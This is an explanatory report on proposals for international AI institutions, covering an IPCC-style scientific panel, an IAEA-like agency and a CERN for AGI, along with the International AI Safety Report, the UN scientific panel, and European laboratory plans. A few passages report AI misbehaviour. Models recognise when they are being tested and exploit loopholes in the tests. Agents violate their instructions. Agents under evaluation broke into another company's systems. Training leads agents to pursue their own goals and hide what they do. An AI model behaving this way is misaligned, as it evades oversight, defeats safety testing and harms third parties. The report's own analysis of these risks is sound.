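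The last of the four, an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN and the international fusion project ITER, would bring leading researchers together to study how to make advanced AI reliable and hard to misuse. The authors expected "risk-conscious" governments such as those of the United States and Britain to lead it at first, together with AI labs and civil society groups, and other countries to join later. They did not think governments alone should run it. Discoveries that mattered for safety would be public, but members could own or license commercially valuable ones, giving countries a reason to take part.

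The Project would depend on the labs for access to their models. A lab might refuse, because an outsider with enough access could copy a model or work out how to build a similar one. Ho and colleagues thought careful design could reduce this risk. Researchers can develop many tests without seeing a model's inner workings. Other research, such as work on how a model arrives at its answers, does need that access, but older and less sensitive models may be good enough.

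The Project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies building the dangerous systems. The paper suggested letting researchers hold posts in both places, but still left open whether a Project would be the best use of scarce experts.

### How the four fit Hassabis's three analogies

The Commission is the same idea as an IPCC for AI. The Governance Organisation would do what Hassabis wanted from an IAEA, but most of its proposed work looks more like aviation regulation, in which national authorities supervise companies and an international body checks on those authorities. The organisation might later have its own inspectors.

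The AI Safety Project matches the CERN for AI safety that Hassabis proposed in 2023. His later CERN for AGI would build the technology itself. Ho and colleagues considered that idea mainly under the Collaborative, and mostly as a way to share the technology. A joint laboratory that built AGI would avoid two of the difficulties they saw in the Safety Project, because it would have its own models to study and its safety researchers would work alongside the people building them. But it would also take over building AGI, the main ambition of companies like Google DeepMind, whereas the Safety Project would need only access to their models and some of their experts' time.

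The eight questions give these results for the four institutions in the paper:

| Question | Commission | Governance Organisation | Collaborative | Safety Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Given | Given | Given | Given |
| Members | Hinted at | Hinted at | Hinted at | Hinted at |
| Legal basis | Hinted at | Hinted at | Hinted at | Hinted at |
| Funding | Absent | Absent | Hinted at | Hinted at |
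| Powers | Given | Hinted at | Hinted at | Given |
| Trigger | Absent | Hinted at | Absent | Absent |
| Compliance | Absent | Hinted at | Absent | Absent |
| Existing labs | Absent | Hinted at | Given | Given |

Nine of the 32 answers are missing from the paper, a much smaller share than from Hassabis's statements. The paper is most concrete about the role of existing labs. They would be suppliers to the Collaborative, and they would lend models and researchers to the Safety Project under negotiated agreements. This also makes the Project's powers clear, since it would have none over a lab that refused to take part.

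Many of the details marked "hinted at" are lists of options. For example, the Governance Organisation might include every country, or start with a group of like-minded countries that could decide faster but might find it harder to bring in the others. The paper explains this trade-off well but recommends neither option. On legal basis, it leaves open whether governments should create new organisations or adapt old ones.

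Neither the paper nor the interviews give much detail on funding or on which AI systems would come under international oversight. The paper expects members to pool resources for the Collaborative and the Safety Project but gives no figure for either, although its authors knew that staying at the frontier was expensive. It says the Governance Organisation should concentrate on systems that pose significant global risks, but also that it would be hard to decide which systems those are, and the agency could not do much until that was decided.

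### Later research from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's researchers kept working on international governance. Barnhart co-wrote *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) with Claire Dennis of the Centre for the Governance of AI, Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Global AI Risks Initiative and others. It is about an existing forum for governments, the series of meetings that began at Bletchley Park.

Sébastien Krier, a Google DeepMind policy researcher whom Ho and colleagues thank in their 2023 paper, is among the experts listed in *Building CERN for AI*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations' detailed plan for a European-led laboratory. His listing does not mean that Google DeepMind supports the plan. The company does not appear to have published a later paper that settles the questions the 2023 paper left open about any of its four institutions.

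### Is it fair to expect a design?

One defence of Hassabis is that an executive makes a comparison to start a discussion, and that drafting treaties is a job for governments. In 2023 he asked for little more than a starting point, wanting to "start with something like the IPCC" and then "build up from there". Ho's post similarly calls analogies "a useful start" and warns that AI will be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology. People would also suspect a company that proposed a finished treaty of writing the rules to suit itself. Hassabis thinks that rules for AI go out of date within two years, which gave him some reason not to commit to details early.

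Vague proposals, however, are hard to criticise. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, from the research group Forethought, sets out a detailed plan. It says many of the specifics are probably wrong, but includes them in the hope that they will make the reasoning easier to understand and improve. The plan might also be useful if the political mood changed suddenly and leaders wanted to set up a project quickly. Hassabis was hoping for such a change, so he had the same reason to have a design ready.

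Other proposals answered some of the questions that DeepMind's leaders left open. The Centre for Future Generations names the first members and the EU treaty article under which they could set up a laboratory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) makes access to advanced chips the main reason for states to join. Both plans may be unworkable, but they are specific enough for a government to say what it objects to.

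The defence is convincing for October 2023, when few governments had thought about the subject and the first summit was a week away. It is much weaker for spring 2026, when Hassabis had been making the comparisons for two and a half years, his own researchers had long since set out the main choices, and he thought AGI was only a few years off. In July, Axios reported, he did say who would pay for a new body and whom it would answer to. Those questions were probably easier to answer once he was asking one government to act rather than needing many to agree first.

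## Is there now an IPCC for AI?

Two international bodies now assess research on AI for governments: the International AI Safety Report, which came out of the Bletchley Park summit, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both do the main job Hassabis had in mind in 2023, when he wanted to start with something like the IPCC. Neither has the IPCC's most unusual feature, which is that governments negotiate the wording of its conclusions. The US government nominated nobody to advise on the latest Safety Report and voted against appointing the members of the UN panel.

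### How the IPCC works

The IPCC's member states meet in a plenary to set the panel's rules and help decide which questions the next reports will cover. They also nominate scientists to serve as volunteer authors. Governments and outside experts comment on the drafts, and government delegates then approve a short Summary for Policymakers line by line. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a cycle takes six to seven years.

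Line-by-line approval of the summary lets delegates weaken sentences they dislike, but a government that has approved a finding cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign scientists. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, call this approval the IPCC's sharpest independence problem. Approval has also become more difficult as climate change has become more politicised.

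### Which parts suit AI

Some of the IPCC's approach would work for AI with little change. Scientists disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, and a panel can record what they agree on, what they dispute and how strong the evidence is. Keeping the evidence apart from policy advice also lets governments with opposite views on regulation use the same report. Many governments need such a report. According to the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models themselves.

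The IPCC's timetable would be too slow for AI. The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would double about ten times in a six-year IPCC cycle, a roughly thousandfold increase. Between yearly reports, it would still grow three- to eightfold.

An assessment of AI does not have to take six years. The IPCC is slow largely because so many people review its drafts. A smaller panel can publish every year if it accepts less review, though this makes its reports somewhat less reliable. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the short briefs the UN panel can publish between annual reports get less scientific scrutiny than the reports themselves.

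A panel that reviews existing research, as the IPCC does, will miss evidence that companies withhold, however quickly it reports. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, but only a lab's own staff can fully examine an unreleased model. Companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the UN panel, and government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share.

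Defenders of a panel can reply that it can at least list the missing evidence, which gives governments a reason to demand it. Labs can also give trusted outside testers deeper access and let them publish their results. Both responses depend on governments or labs to act. If a lab refuses, a panel of scientists cannot get the evidence, though a regulator or an inspector with legal powers might.

Bargaining over the text could be worse than it is for climate, since governments see AI as a source of both economic and military power. Governments might never approve a sentence about which country's models are least safe if they had to agree on the text line by line. Both of the new bodies avoid this by letting scientists publish without government approval, but governments may then ignore the findings. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations analysis and used to negotiate on AI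 at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues that too much government involvement damages a panel's scientific credibility, while complete isolation can make its findings irrelevant to policymakers.

### The International AI Safety Report

World leaders meeting at Bletchley Park in November 2023 asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI, systems that can do many kinds of task. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the resulting report. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

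His team soon found that one report a year was not enough. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained why they were adding a shorter "Key Update", which they published on 15 October 2025. They published a second on 25 November, covering risk management and technical safeguards, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

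More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and over 30 of them wrote it. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior researchers, civil society groups, companies, and an advisory panel of nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the writers had full discretion over the text and took up comments where they thought it appropriate. Governments could therefore comment through their nominees but had no veto.

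The nominating countries include China but not the United States, although many of the writers work at American universities and research groups. The advisory panel started from the 30 nations that Britain invited to its summit, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Panel members are also supposed to promote the findings at home. Britain still has a large role, since its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, the institute Bengio founded in Quebec.

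The second edition covers less ground than the first. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects in order to concentrate on risks at the frontier. Bengio and colleagues sort these into three groups: malicious use, such as cyberattacks; malfunctions, including loss of control; and damage to wider systems, such as the labour market. Among their findings:

- Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.
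- Models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.
- Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models in 2025, but most such efforts were still voluntary.

The finding about tests is a problem for any assessment panel, because if models behave differently when tested, published results become less reliable just when governments most need them. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the edition also raises the problem that developers often keep key information to themselves.

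Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy. They consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

One of their figures shows how quickly such a report can go out of date. In February 2026, they wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By December, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

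### The UN panel

The UN's effort also began in 2023, when the Secretary-General convened a temporary High-Level Advisory Body on AI. In 2024 the body proposed an international scientific panel and a global dialogue on governing AI. Member states committed to both that September in the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly set them up by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*.

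Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and publish one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive". They present the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution set up as a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups. They can also publish thematic briefs when they see the need. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot join.

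The panel is not allowed to cover military AI. This rules out some of the risks that worry Hassabis, who has named rogue nations among those who might misuse the technology. In its first report, the panel also applied this limit to chemical and biological weapons, leaving out risks in the military domain.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel in the autumn of 2025, and the Secretary-General recommended 40 of them. Appointing them was more contentious than creating the panel. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote, and its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the UN record of the meeting, the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel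 but objected to the Russian member, a manager at the state-owned bank Sberbank.

Despite the vote, two professors from American universities, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are members for the United States. But the US government can treat the panel's reports as the product of a body it opposed, and by the panel's figures, the country has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

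### What the UN panel has published

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and chose Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs. They released the preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva the following week. Its main warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. The members write that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will not violate their instructions, and some already have.

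They also say they cannot yet tell whether the time AI saves on individual tasks will add up to faster economic growth, or how much AI raises the risk of an intentionally created pandemic. They found many policies for governing AI but little evidence of how well these work.

A thematic brief published on 21 September was a better test of speed. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a real system had now combined three conditions that researchers had long warned could together lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it.

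The panel's immediate explanation was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious explanation was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they are doing. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

Governments had this assessment within months of the incident, while an IPCC-style review would have taken years. However, the panel released it as an advance unedited version, before the usual checks were complete.

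The later *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* covers how countries can build the skills and institutions to benefit from AI, and says they need not develop frontier models to do so. The UN Innovation Network (UNIN) listed the brief on 20 November. At the February vote, China had asked for capacity-building to be a "core issue", as developing countries had often done before. It is unclear whether that is why the panel chose the subject.

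### How the two bodies compare with the IPCC

| Feature | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Two UN agencies, 1988 | Bletchley Park summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Government involvement | 195 member states run it | 29 countries nominate advisers | General Assembly appoints members |
| Authors | Hundreds of volunteer scientists | Over 30 writers under a chair | 40 appointed experts |
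| Evidence | Published research | Existing research | Existing research |
| Final say over the text | Governments, for the summary | Chair and writing team | Panel members |
| Main reports | Every six to seven years | About once a year | Once a year |
| Subject | Climate change | Risks of the most capable general-purpose AI | Non-military AI, benefits as well as risks |
| Policy recommendations | None | None | None |

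The UN panel is closer to the IPCC in standing because almost every country had a say in setting it up, but the Safety Report has a more developed review process. Both qualify as an IPCC for AI if that means regular scientific assessment for governments, but no body yet qualifies if governments themselves must endorse the findings.

This was partly a choice. According to Oweke, developing countries negotiating over the UN panel wanted governments to have some role in guiding it and a larger one in nominating experts, while richer countries fiercely opposed anything that might let governments influence its work. The IPCC's plenary settles questions such as how authors reach decisions and handle conflicts of interest. The UN panel has no plenary, and the governments could agree only on a vague resolution that left such rules open.

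When the Assembly appointed the members, Britain urged them to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish the rules. Tucker and colleagues, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, were still asking for those rules in July. They complained that the preliminary report presents a "broad consensus" that no member has to agree with in full, and does not show where the experts differed. The IPCC's agreed terms for certainty would have been useful. The panel wrote the report in about three months, which may explain some of the gaps, but readers cannot tell how many of the 40 members supported a given sentence.

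Keeping governments out of the drafting does not make the text neutral. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI describes machine systems that perceive, learn and act but does not mention the people who develop and train them. Salvaggio thinks the members tried to be neutral but made a political choice that could weaken accountability in policies based on the report.

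The panel's independence from companies is also in doubt. Governments of all kinds wanted it free of influence from big technology firms, Oweke writes, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for American ones. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page lists their employers as Microsoft, Meta, Salesforce and Google DeepMind, where Joëlle Barral leads research on AI and healthcare. Company scientists know things about frontier models that outsiders do not, which is a reason to include some. Members must disclose their interests, but Tucker and colleagues point out that the preliminary report contains no individual declarations. The IPCC does not publish such declarations either, though a standing committee reviews them in confidence.

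Tucker and colleagues also noticed that the panel criticises developers for assessing their own models, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers, or groups close to them, for its claims about what AI can do. The panel could hardly have avoided this because so little independent evidence was available, but it could have explained how it accounted for it.

Funding may also be a weak point, because the General Assembly gave the panel's secretariat no new budget and invited voluntary contributions instead. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder whose wealth comes from the technology sector, have given money or in-kind support. The Assembly may also reconsider the panel's terms of reference in 2027, when the panel's first comprehensive report is due.

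### Where the idea came from

The idea of an IPCC for AI predates Hassabis's interview of October 2023. In 2018, Canada and France announced plans for an international panel on AI inspired by the IPCC. Those plans led two years later to a looser forum, the Global Partnership on AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who had left DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, once Google's chief executive, revived the idea in the *Financial Times* a few days before Hassabis's interview appeared. They proposed an independent, expert-led panel that would inform governments about what AI could do and what was likely to come next, while leaving regulation to governments.

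The Safety Report and the UN panel do much of what Suleyman and Schmidt asked for. But several groups were working on similar ideas in 2023, including researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere who proposed a Commission on Frontier AI that July. Bengio co-wrote their paper and has since led both of the new assessments. His involvement connects the paper to the institutions more directly than anything Hassabis said, though Bengio did not create either body and governments had their own reasons for wanting an assessment.

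No official account of either body's origin credits Hassabis. Bengio and colleagues trace the Safety Report to the leaders who met at Bletchley Park. The General Assembly's resolution names no individual, and the UN panel's FAQ credits the Global Digital Compact and the High-Level Advisory Body. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, also calls the panel the direct product of the advisory body's recommendation. The panel's preliminary report cites Google DeepMind's AlphaFold as an example of AI's benefits and lists the company's safety framework among its references.

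Google had a more direct connection through James Manyika, its senior vice president for research, technology and society. He co-chaired the advisory body with Carme Artigas, formerly Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, when it recommended the UN panel. This is weak evidence that Google brought the panel about, because the advisory body had dozens of members and the UN's member states made the final decision. Manyika and Google DeepMind's Allan Dafoe are also among the informal reviewers of the 2026 Safety Report, and the company reviewed a draft, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

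## Would a CERN for AGI work, and has any government tried to build one?

No government has built the CERN for AGI that Hassabis describes, in which the world's best scientists would work together on the last steps to AGI. The European Union has come closest, at least in name. The president of the European Commission has compared her plans for AI to CERN since 2024, and seven European countries launched a joint AI laboratory on 2 December 2026. Those countries want Europe to depend less on American and Chinese technology, so their laboratory would add a competitor to the race that Hassabis hoped a CERN would replace.

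### How CERN works

Twelve countries founded CERN in 1954 under a treaty, the CERN convention. Many of Europe's best scientists were leaving for the United States, and no European country could match American or Soviet research alone. According to Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, the founders also thought that Europe's recovery and independence depended on mastering atomic technology.

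CERN's founders kept the laboratory out of rivalries between states by limiting what it does. Its convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them available. Countries therefore gave up very little by joining. Britain and France, for example, were founding members and still built nuclear weapons at home.

CERN's members pay for its regular budget through yearly contributions in proportion to their national income, though CERN also accepts some private donations. Because the treaty binds members to pay, CERN can plan projects that last for decades. Physicists come for a few months or years, use the accelerators, and take what they learn back to their own universities. Each country has two delegates on the council, one representing its government and the other its scientists.

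Chatham House adds that CERN has the legal privileges and immunities of an intergovernmental organisation, which give it more protection from political pressure than any national laboratory has. Politics still affects CERN, whose council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine.

CERN holds together because its members share a machine that nobody else has, so physicists who want to work with the Large Hadron Collider have to go through CERN. AI researchers would not depend on a CERN for AGI in this way, because they can get a job at Google if they want to work with the largest computers.

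### Three things "CERN for AI" can mean

Miles Brundage, one of the co-authors of the 2023 paper on international institutions, has his own vision of a CERN for AI. In Brundage, *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he lists what his definition leaves open, including the project's goals, which countries would belong, what they would gain, and whether it would start from scratch or build on existing companies. Depending on the answers, the phrase can describe at least three very different institutions:

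- A safety laboratory would study how to make AI systems reliable and hard to misuse, while companies went on building their own. The AI Safety Project in the 2023 paper is an example.
- A shared facility would give researchers and smaller companies the computing power, and perhaps the models, that only the largest companies can now afford. This is the closest to what CERN does for physicists.
- A sole builder would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop AGI. Governments would have to stop everyone else.

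In 2023 Hassabis was asking for a safety laboratory. Since 2024 he has talked about a joint project to take the last steps to AGI, which sounds more like a sole builder, but he has not said that other projects would be illegal. He came closest in February 2025, when he wanted an inspectorate to "deal with" unsafe projects, though a rival project that the inspectors considered safe could presumably continue.

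This is a serious gap, because Hassabis wants the joint project to gain more time, perhaps the ten extra years he mentioned at Stanford. If companies were free to keep racing, the project would have to keep up with them, or somebody else would build AGI first. It could take the extra time only if the others stopped, so his version needs either a sole builder or an agreement with nearly the same effect.

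### A European laboratory for €30 billion

*CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, sets out a design that combines a shared facility with a research laboratory. The International Center for Future Generations, a Belgian think tank (now the Centre for Future Generations), published it on 4 September 2024. They wanted the EU to have "a seat at the table" in AI and to invent AI that people can trust.

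Their laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over three years. The detailed estimate comes to €31.5 billion:

- €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each of which contains two AI chips
- €6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure
- €5 billion for the equipment that connects the chips
- €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff, at an average of €500,000 a year each
- €2.5 billion for energy and other running costs

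The chips would sit on one to five large campuses, since spreading them over every member country would slow training. The researchers would work together in one place. Juijn and colleagues expected politicians to want a share for each country and warned that this would use public money very inefficiently. They cited ALT-EDIC, in which 16 member states were trying to train models in their own languages with a total budget of under €100 million.

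Even with €30 billion, they did not expect Europe to beat American companies by using the same methods. The laboratory would instead run three to ten research programmes on approaches that companies neglect. One might try to prove mathematically that a system cannot break certain limits, and another might study what happens inside a model and how to change it. If all the programmes failed, the EU could rent out the computers.

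The money would be hard to find. The EU's main research programme, Horizon Europe, has a little over €95 billion for seven years. Juijn and colleagues thought it unrealistic to take €30 billion from the existing EU budget, so they suggested that member states borrow together, as they did during the pandemic, or pool their money with companies. CERN's regular budget comes from public money, which helps protect its independence. Juijn and colleagues would admit companies that passed a screening, though they warned that some might sacrifice trustworthiness for speed.

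They left the laboratory's legal form and the role of national governments to a later institutional blueprint. In it, the Centre for Future Generations presents the laboratory as the kind of ambitious public project that Mario Draghi called for in his report on Europe's economy. Safety is a real part of this plan, but the competitiveness argument is the one that would persuade a finance minister.

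### MAGIC, the only laboratory allowed to build advanced AI

In October 2023, the month of Hassabis's *Guardian* interview, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an institution, MAGIC, that would be the only one in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. An international treaty would set it up, and the countries that signed would ban everyone else from training models with more than a certain amount of computing power.

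They suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations for a training run. Juijn and colleagues estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, took about ten times as many, or 10²⁵. The ban would therefore have stopped companies from training another model like GPT-4, which was already on sale. Specialised systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could have continued.

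Governments would enforce the limit mainly through the companies that rent out computing power, which already know how large their customers' training runs are. Later, governments would also have to track AI chips and refuse to sell them to countries that did not join the treaty or broke it.

Researchers at MAGIC would first try to match existing models with designs they could prove to be safe. They would then move slowly towards more capable ones. If they could not prove a design safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be specialised scientific systems like AlphaFold. All members would receive the scientific results, since sharing them with one more country costs almost nothing.

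This is close to what Hassabis described at Stanford, with specialised AI first and careful tests at each step towards AGI. The large difference is that Hausenloy and colleagues also say companies like his would have to give up frontier development.

A second paper, *Taking control* (2023), also proposes MAGIC as the world's only AGI project and argues that it would put dangerous technology under democratic oversight. World leaders and AI experts would decide when it was safe to go further.

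The treaty and the ban would both be hard to get, and Hausenloy and colleagues say they leave political feasibility aside. They imagine the United States and a small group of other countries first passing national bans, then turning these into a treaty. They also admit that the limit would have to fall as training became more efficient. Each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the ban, which would make it harder to enforce and probably less popular.

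### How well does the comparison with CERN hold?

CERN's members can share everything because finding the Higgs boson first gives no one a commercial or military advantage. AGI could be very valuable to any company or army that had it. CERN's founders faced a similar problem because nuclear physics had obvious strategic value in 1954. They shared the basic science and left bombs and reactors to national governments. An AI laboratory could likewise share safety research while companies and countries competed over products.

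Doing the same with AGI itself would be much harder. There is no clear line between the science and the application when one system can design a drug, write a business plan and break into a computer network. A ban on military work could stop the laboratory's staff from building weapons, but it could not stop a member state from building them with a copy of the finished system.

Supporters of a sole builder reply that countries falling behind would gain a share of the benefits and some influence by joining. That is plausible for most of the world but less persuasive for the United States, which would be giving up a lead. Hausenloy and colleagues hope that the United States and China might champion the treaty, but their argument for joining is strongest for countries with no frontier labs to give up.

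Companies also have most of the people and chips already. Chatham House expects that a public laboratory without the most capable models would depend on companies to find out what those models can do, and would find out late. Good researchers might not want to work there. Juijn and colleagues hoped to attract them with high salaries, large computers and freedom to try unusual ideas. But the average salary they proposed, €500,000 a year, is small compared with the millions of dollars in shares that they say companies offer the best researchers.

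A public laboratory could grow faster than CERN did. Chatham House points out that AI computers consist of many identical parts, so a laboratory can keep adding chips, while a particle accelerator takes years to build. Governments could also require companies to share safety information, as they do in the aerospace industry. MAGIC would solve the staffing problem by leaving anyone who wanted to work on the most advanced systems with nowhere else to go. The remaining option on Brundage's list, building on existing companies, would bring in their staff and chips but give them a strong hold over an institution meant to be independent of them.

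Openness is another difficulty, because anyone who copies a trained model's files can run it. A laboratory that followed CERN's rule and published everything would give its systems to the whole world. Juijn and colleagues propose two levels of security, with most research open and powerful models and sensitive information kept in a protected part of the laboratory.

For that protected part, they ask for levels 3 to 4 on a security scale from the American think tank RAND that goes up to level 5. A level 4 system can probably resist most standard operations by the most capable hacking organisations, but not their highest-priority ones, and a laboratory close to AGI would be a highest-priority target. Juijn and colleagues accept that the protected part might need level 5 later.

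Hausenloy and colleagues would go much further. They want a site cut off from the internet, possibly in a neutral country such as Singapore. Scientists would work in separate groups, accept monitoring of their private lives, and face prison for revealing secrets. Reviewers would check research before it was shared, even with member states. They cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs with about 130,000 workers, as evidence that such secrecy can work. It is a poor example because Soviet spies inside the project passed on the bomb's design.

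So much secrecy would also remove much of what Hassabis likes about CERN, where scientists from everywhere can criticise each other's work. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a single closed institution might make slower progress on safety than a variety of groups would. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise, although each extra site would also need guarding.

The most serious objection to a sole builder is that it would concentrate power. CERN's near-monopoly on the largest particle accelerators gives it no power over non-physicists, but whoever controlled the only AGI might have power over everyone. Defenders can answer that a few companies already have too much power over AI and that a treaty would at least give governments a say. *Taking control* calls this democratic oversight, although many of the overseeing governments would not be democracies.

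Hausenloy and colleagues offer members a fair share of the benefits, but they do not explain how members would vote, so it is unclear how much control each would have. The largest states are unlikely to accept CERN's rule of one vote per country, and giving them a veto would leave the other members dependent on them. Hassabis avoids part of this problem because he wants different countries to have their own AGIs once the joint project has found safe designs. But for a time the project's leaders alone would have the technology, and they would have to be willing to hand it over.

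These objections are much weaker against a safety laboratory. It does not need to own the best models, its discoveries are worth sharing with rivals, and a government that distrusts it loses little by letting it exist. Although it would not replace national rules or slow the race, it is the only one of the three versions for which CERN is a good model.

### How the phrase reached Brussels

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised in July 2024 to propose a European AI Research Council, through which she said Europe would pool its resources much as it had at CERN (The Next Web, 2024).

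She used it again in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, where Hassabis was also calling for a CERN for AGI. She was announcing InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe, including €20 billion for AI gigafactories, very large data centres where companies and scientists could train advanced models. She called this public-private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI", according to EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 200m AI investment plan at Paris action summit* (the headline should say 200 billion). The comparison with CERN had moved from a research body to a set of data centres, though the research council was still part of the plan, and the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025) repeats the promise to set one up.

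Von der Leyen probably did not get the idea from Hassabis. Hoos and Irgens write that thousands of European AI researchers had been calling for a CERN for AI for nearly ten years, mainly so that Europe could control an important technology. Her reasons were like theirs, while Hassabis used the comparison to talk about the whole world completing AGI safely.

Hoos and Irgens lead CAIRNE, a European network of AI laboratories that has its own plan for a research centre, so they are not neutral judges. They accuse von der Leyen of "playing with words". They argue that CERN has a treaty, independence from industry and from any one government, a council that includes scientists, stable public money, a single main site, and visitors who take knowledge home, and that the Commission's programmes have none of these. They are right about the treaty and the single site, though a large computer shared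 by many researchers has something in common with an accelerator.

### What Europe is paying for

The gigafactories are the most expensive programme the Commission has compared with CERN. The Commission opened bidding on 30 July 2026 (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, Associated Press). It is offering €10 billion of public money for seven sites and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors. Each site should have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips, which would make it about four times as powerful as the data centres now running in the EU.

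The Commission wants these sites because European leaders fear that foreign governments could use their countries' technology against Europe. President Trump has attacked the EU's technology rules, and China has restricted supplies of minerals that the industry needs. A gigafactory would help a European company train a model whether or not the model was safe.

The research programme is much smaller. In November 2025 the Commission launched RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, with €107 million from Horizon Europe. CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research* describes RAISE as a distributed network, so RAISE lacks the single site that Hoos and Irgens consider essential. The pilot also includes €600 million for access to gigafactories and €75 million to train researchers, according to *EU launches €107M RAISE virtual institute to accelerate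 AI-driven science* (Gülen, 2025).

While the Commission was still designing RAISE, the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the European blueprint, argued in *Raise the bar* that RAISE could become the research half of a CERN for AI. So far RAISE has mostly focused on helping scientists in other fields use AI. In October 2026 the Commission asked companies and foundations to contribute models, computing power, data or training. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia and the French AI company Mistral among the first to make a pledge.

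Nineteen EU countries started a separate industrial programme, IPCEI-AI, in September 2026. They want more than €10 billion to go into AI technologies for European industry, according to *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026). Apart from the number of countries involved, the programme has little in common with CERN.

### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland joined the Commission in launching the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), the first of these projects to include a dedicated laboratory for new kinds of AI. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the announcement from the French president's office, describes an open, non-profit laboratory for research that is too slow to interest investors and needs too much computing power for a university. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with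 private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory should begin work in the second quarter of 2027.

France, Germany and the Commission had planned something very similar for early 2026. In *Frontier AI initiative*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations welcomed their promise of the world's best-funded non-profit AI project, with models that would be more reliable and more capable. EFAI is also a non-profit and includes the same founders, so it may be the earlier plan under a new name, launched most of a year late.

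EFAI has more than €1 billion in initial funding. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD and the German technology company Schwarz Digits, have committed €800 million over five years, but it is not clear whether the €1 billion includes this money. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of computing on AI chips each year for five years.

The 100 million hours equal about 11,400 chips running day and night for a year. A single gigafactory should have at least 100,000 chips, almost nine times as many. The European laboratory that Juijn and colleagues designed would have had 400,000, counting each superchip as two. By 2024 Google had ordered twice that many of the same chips, on top of millions of its own.

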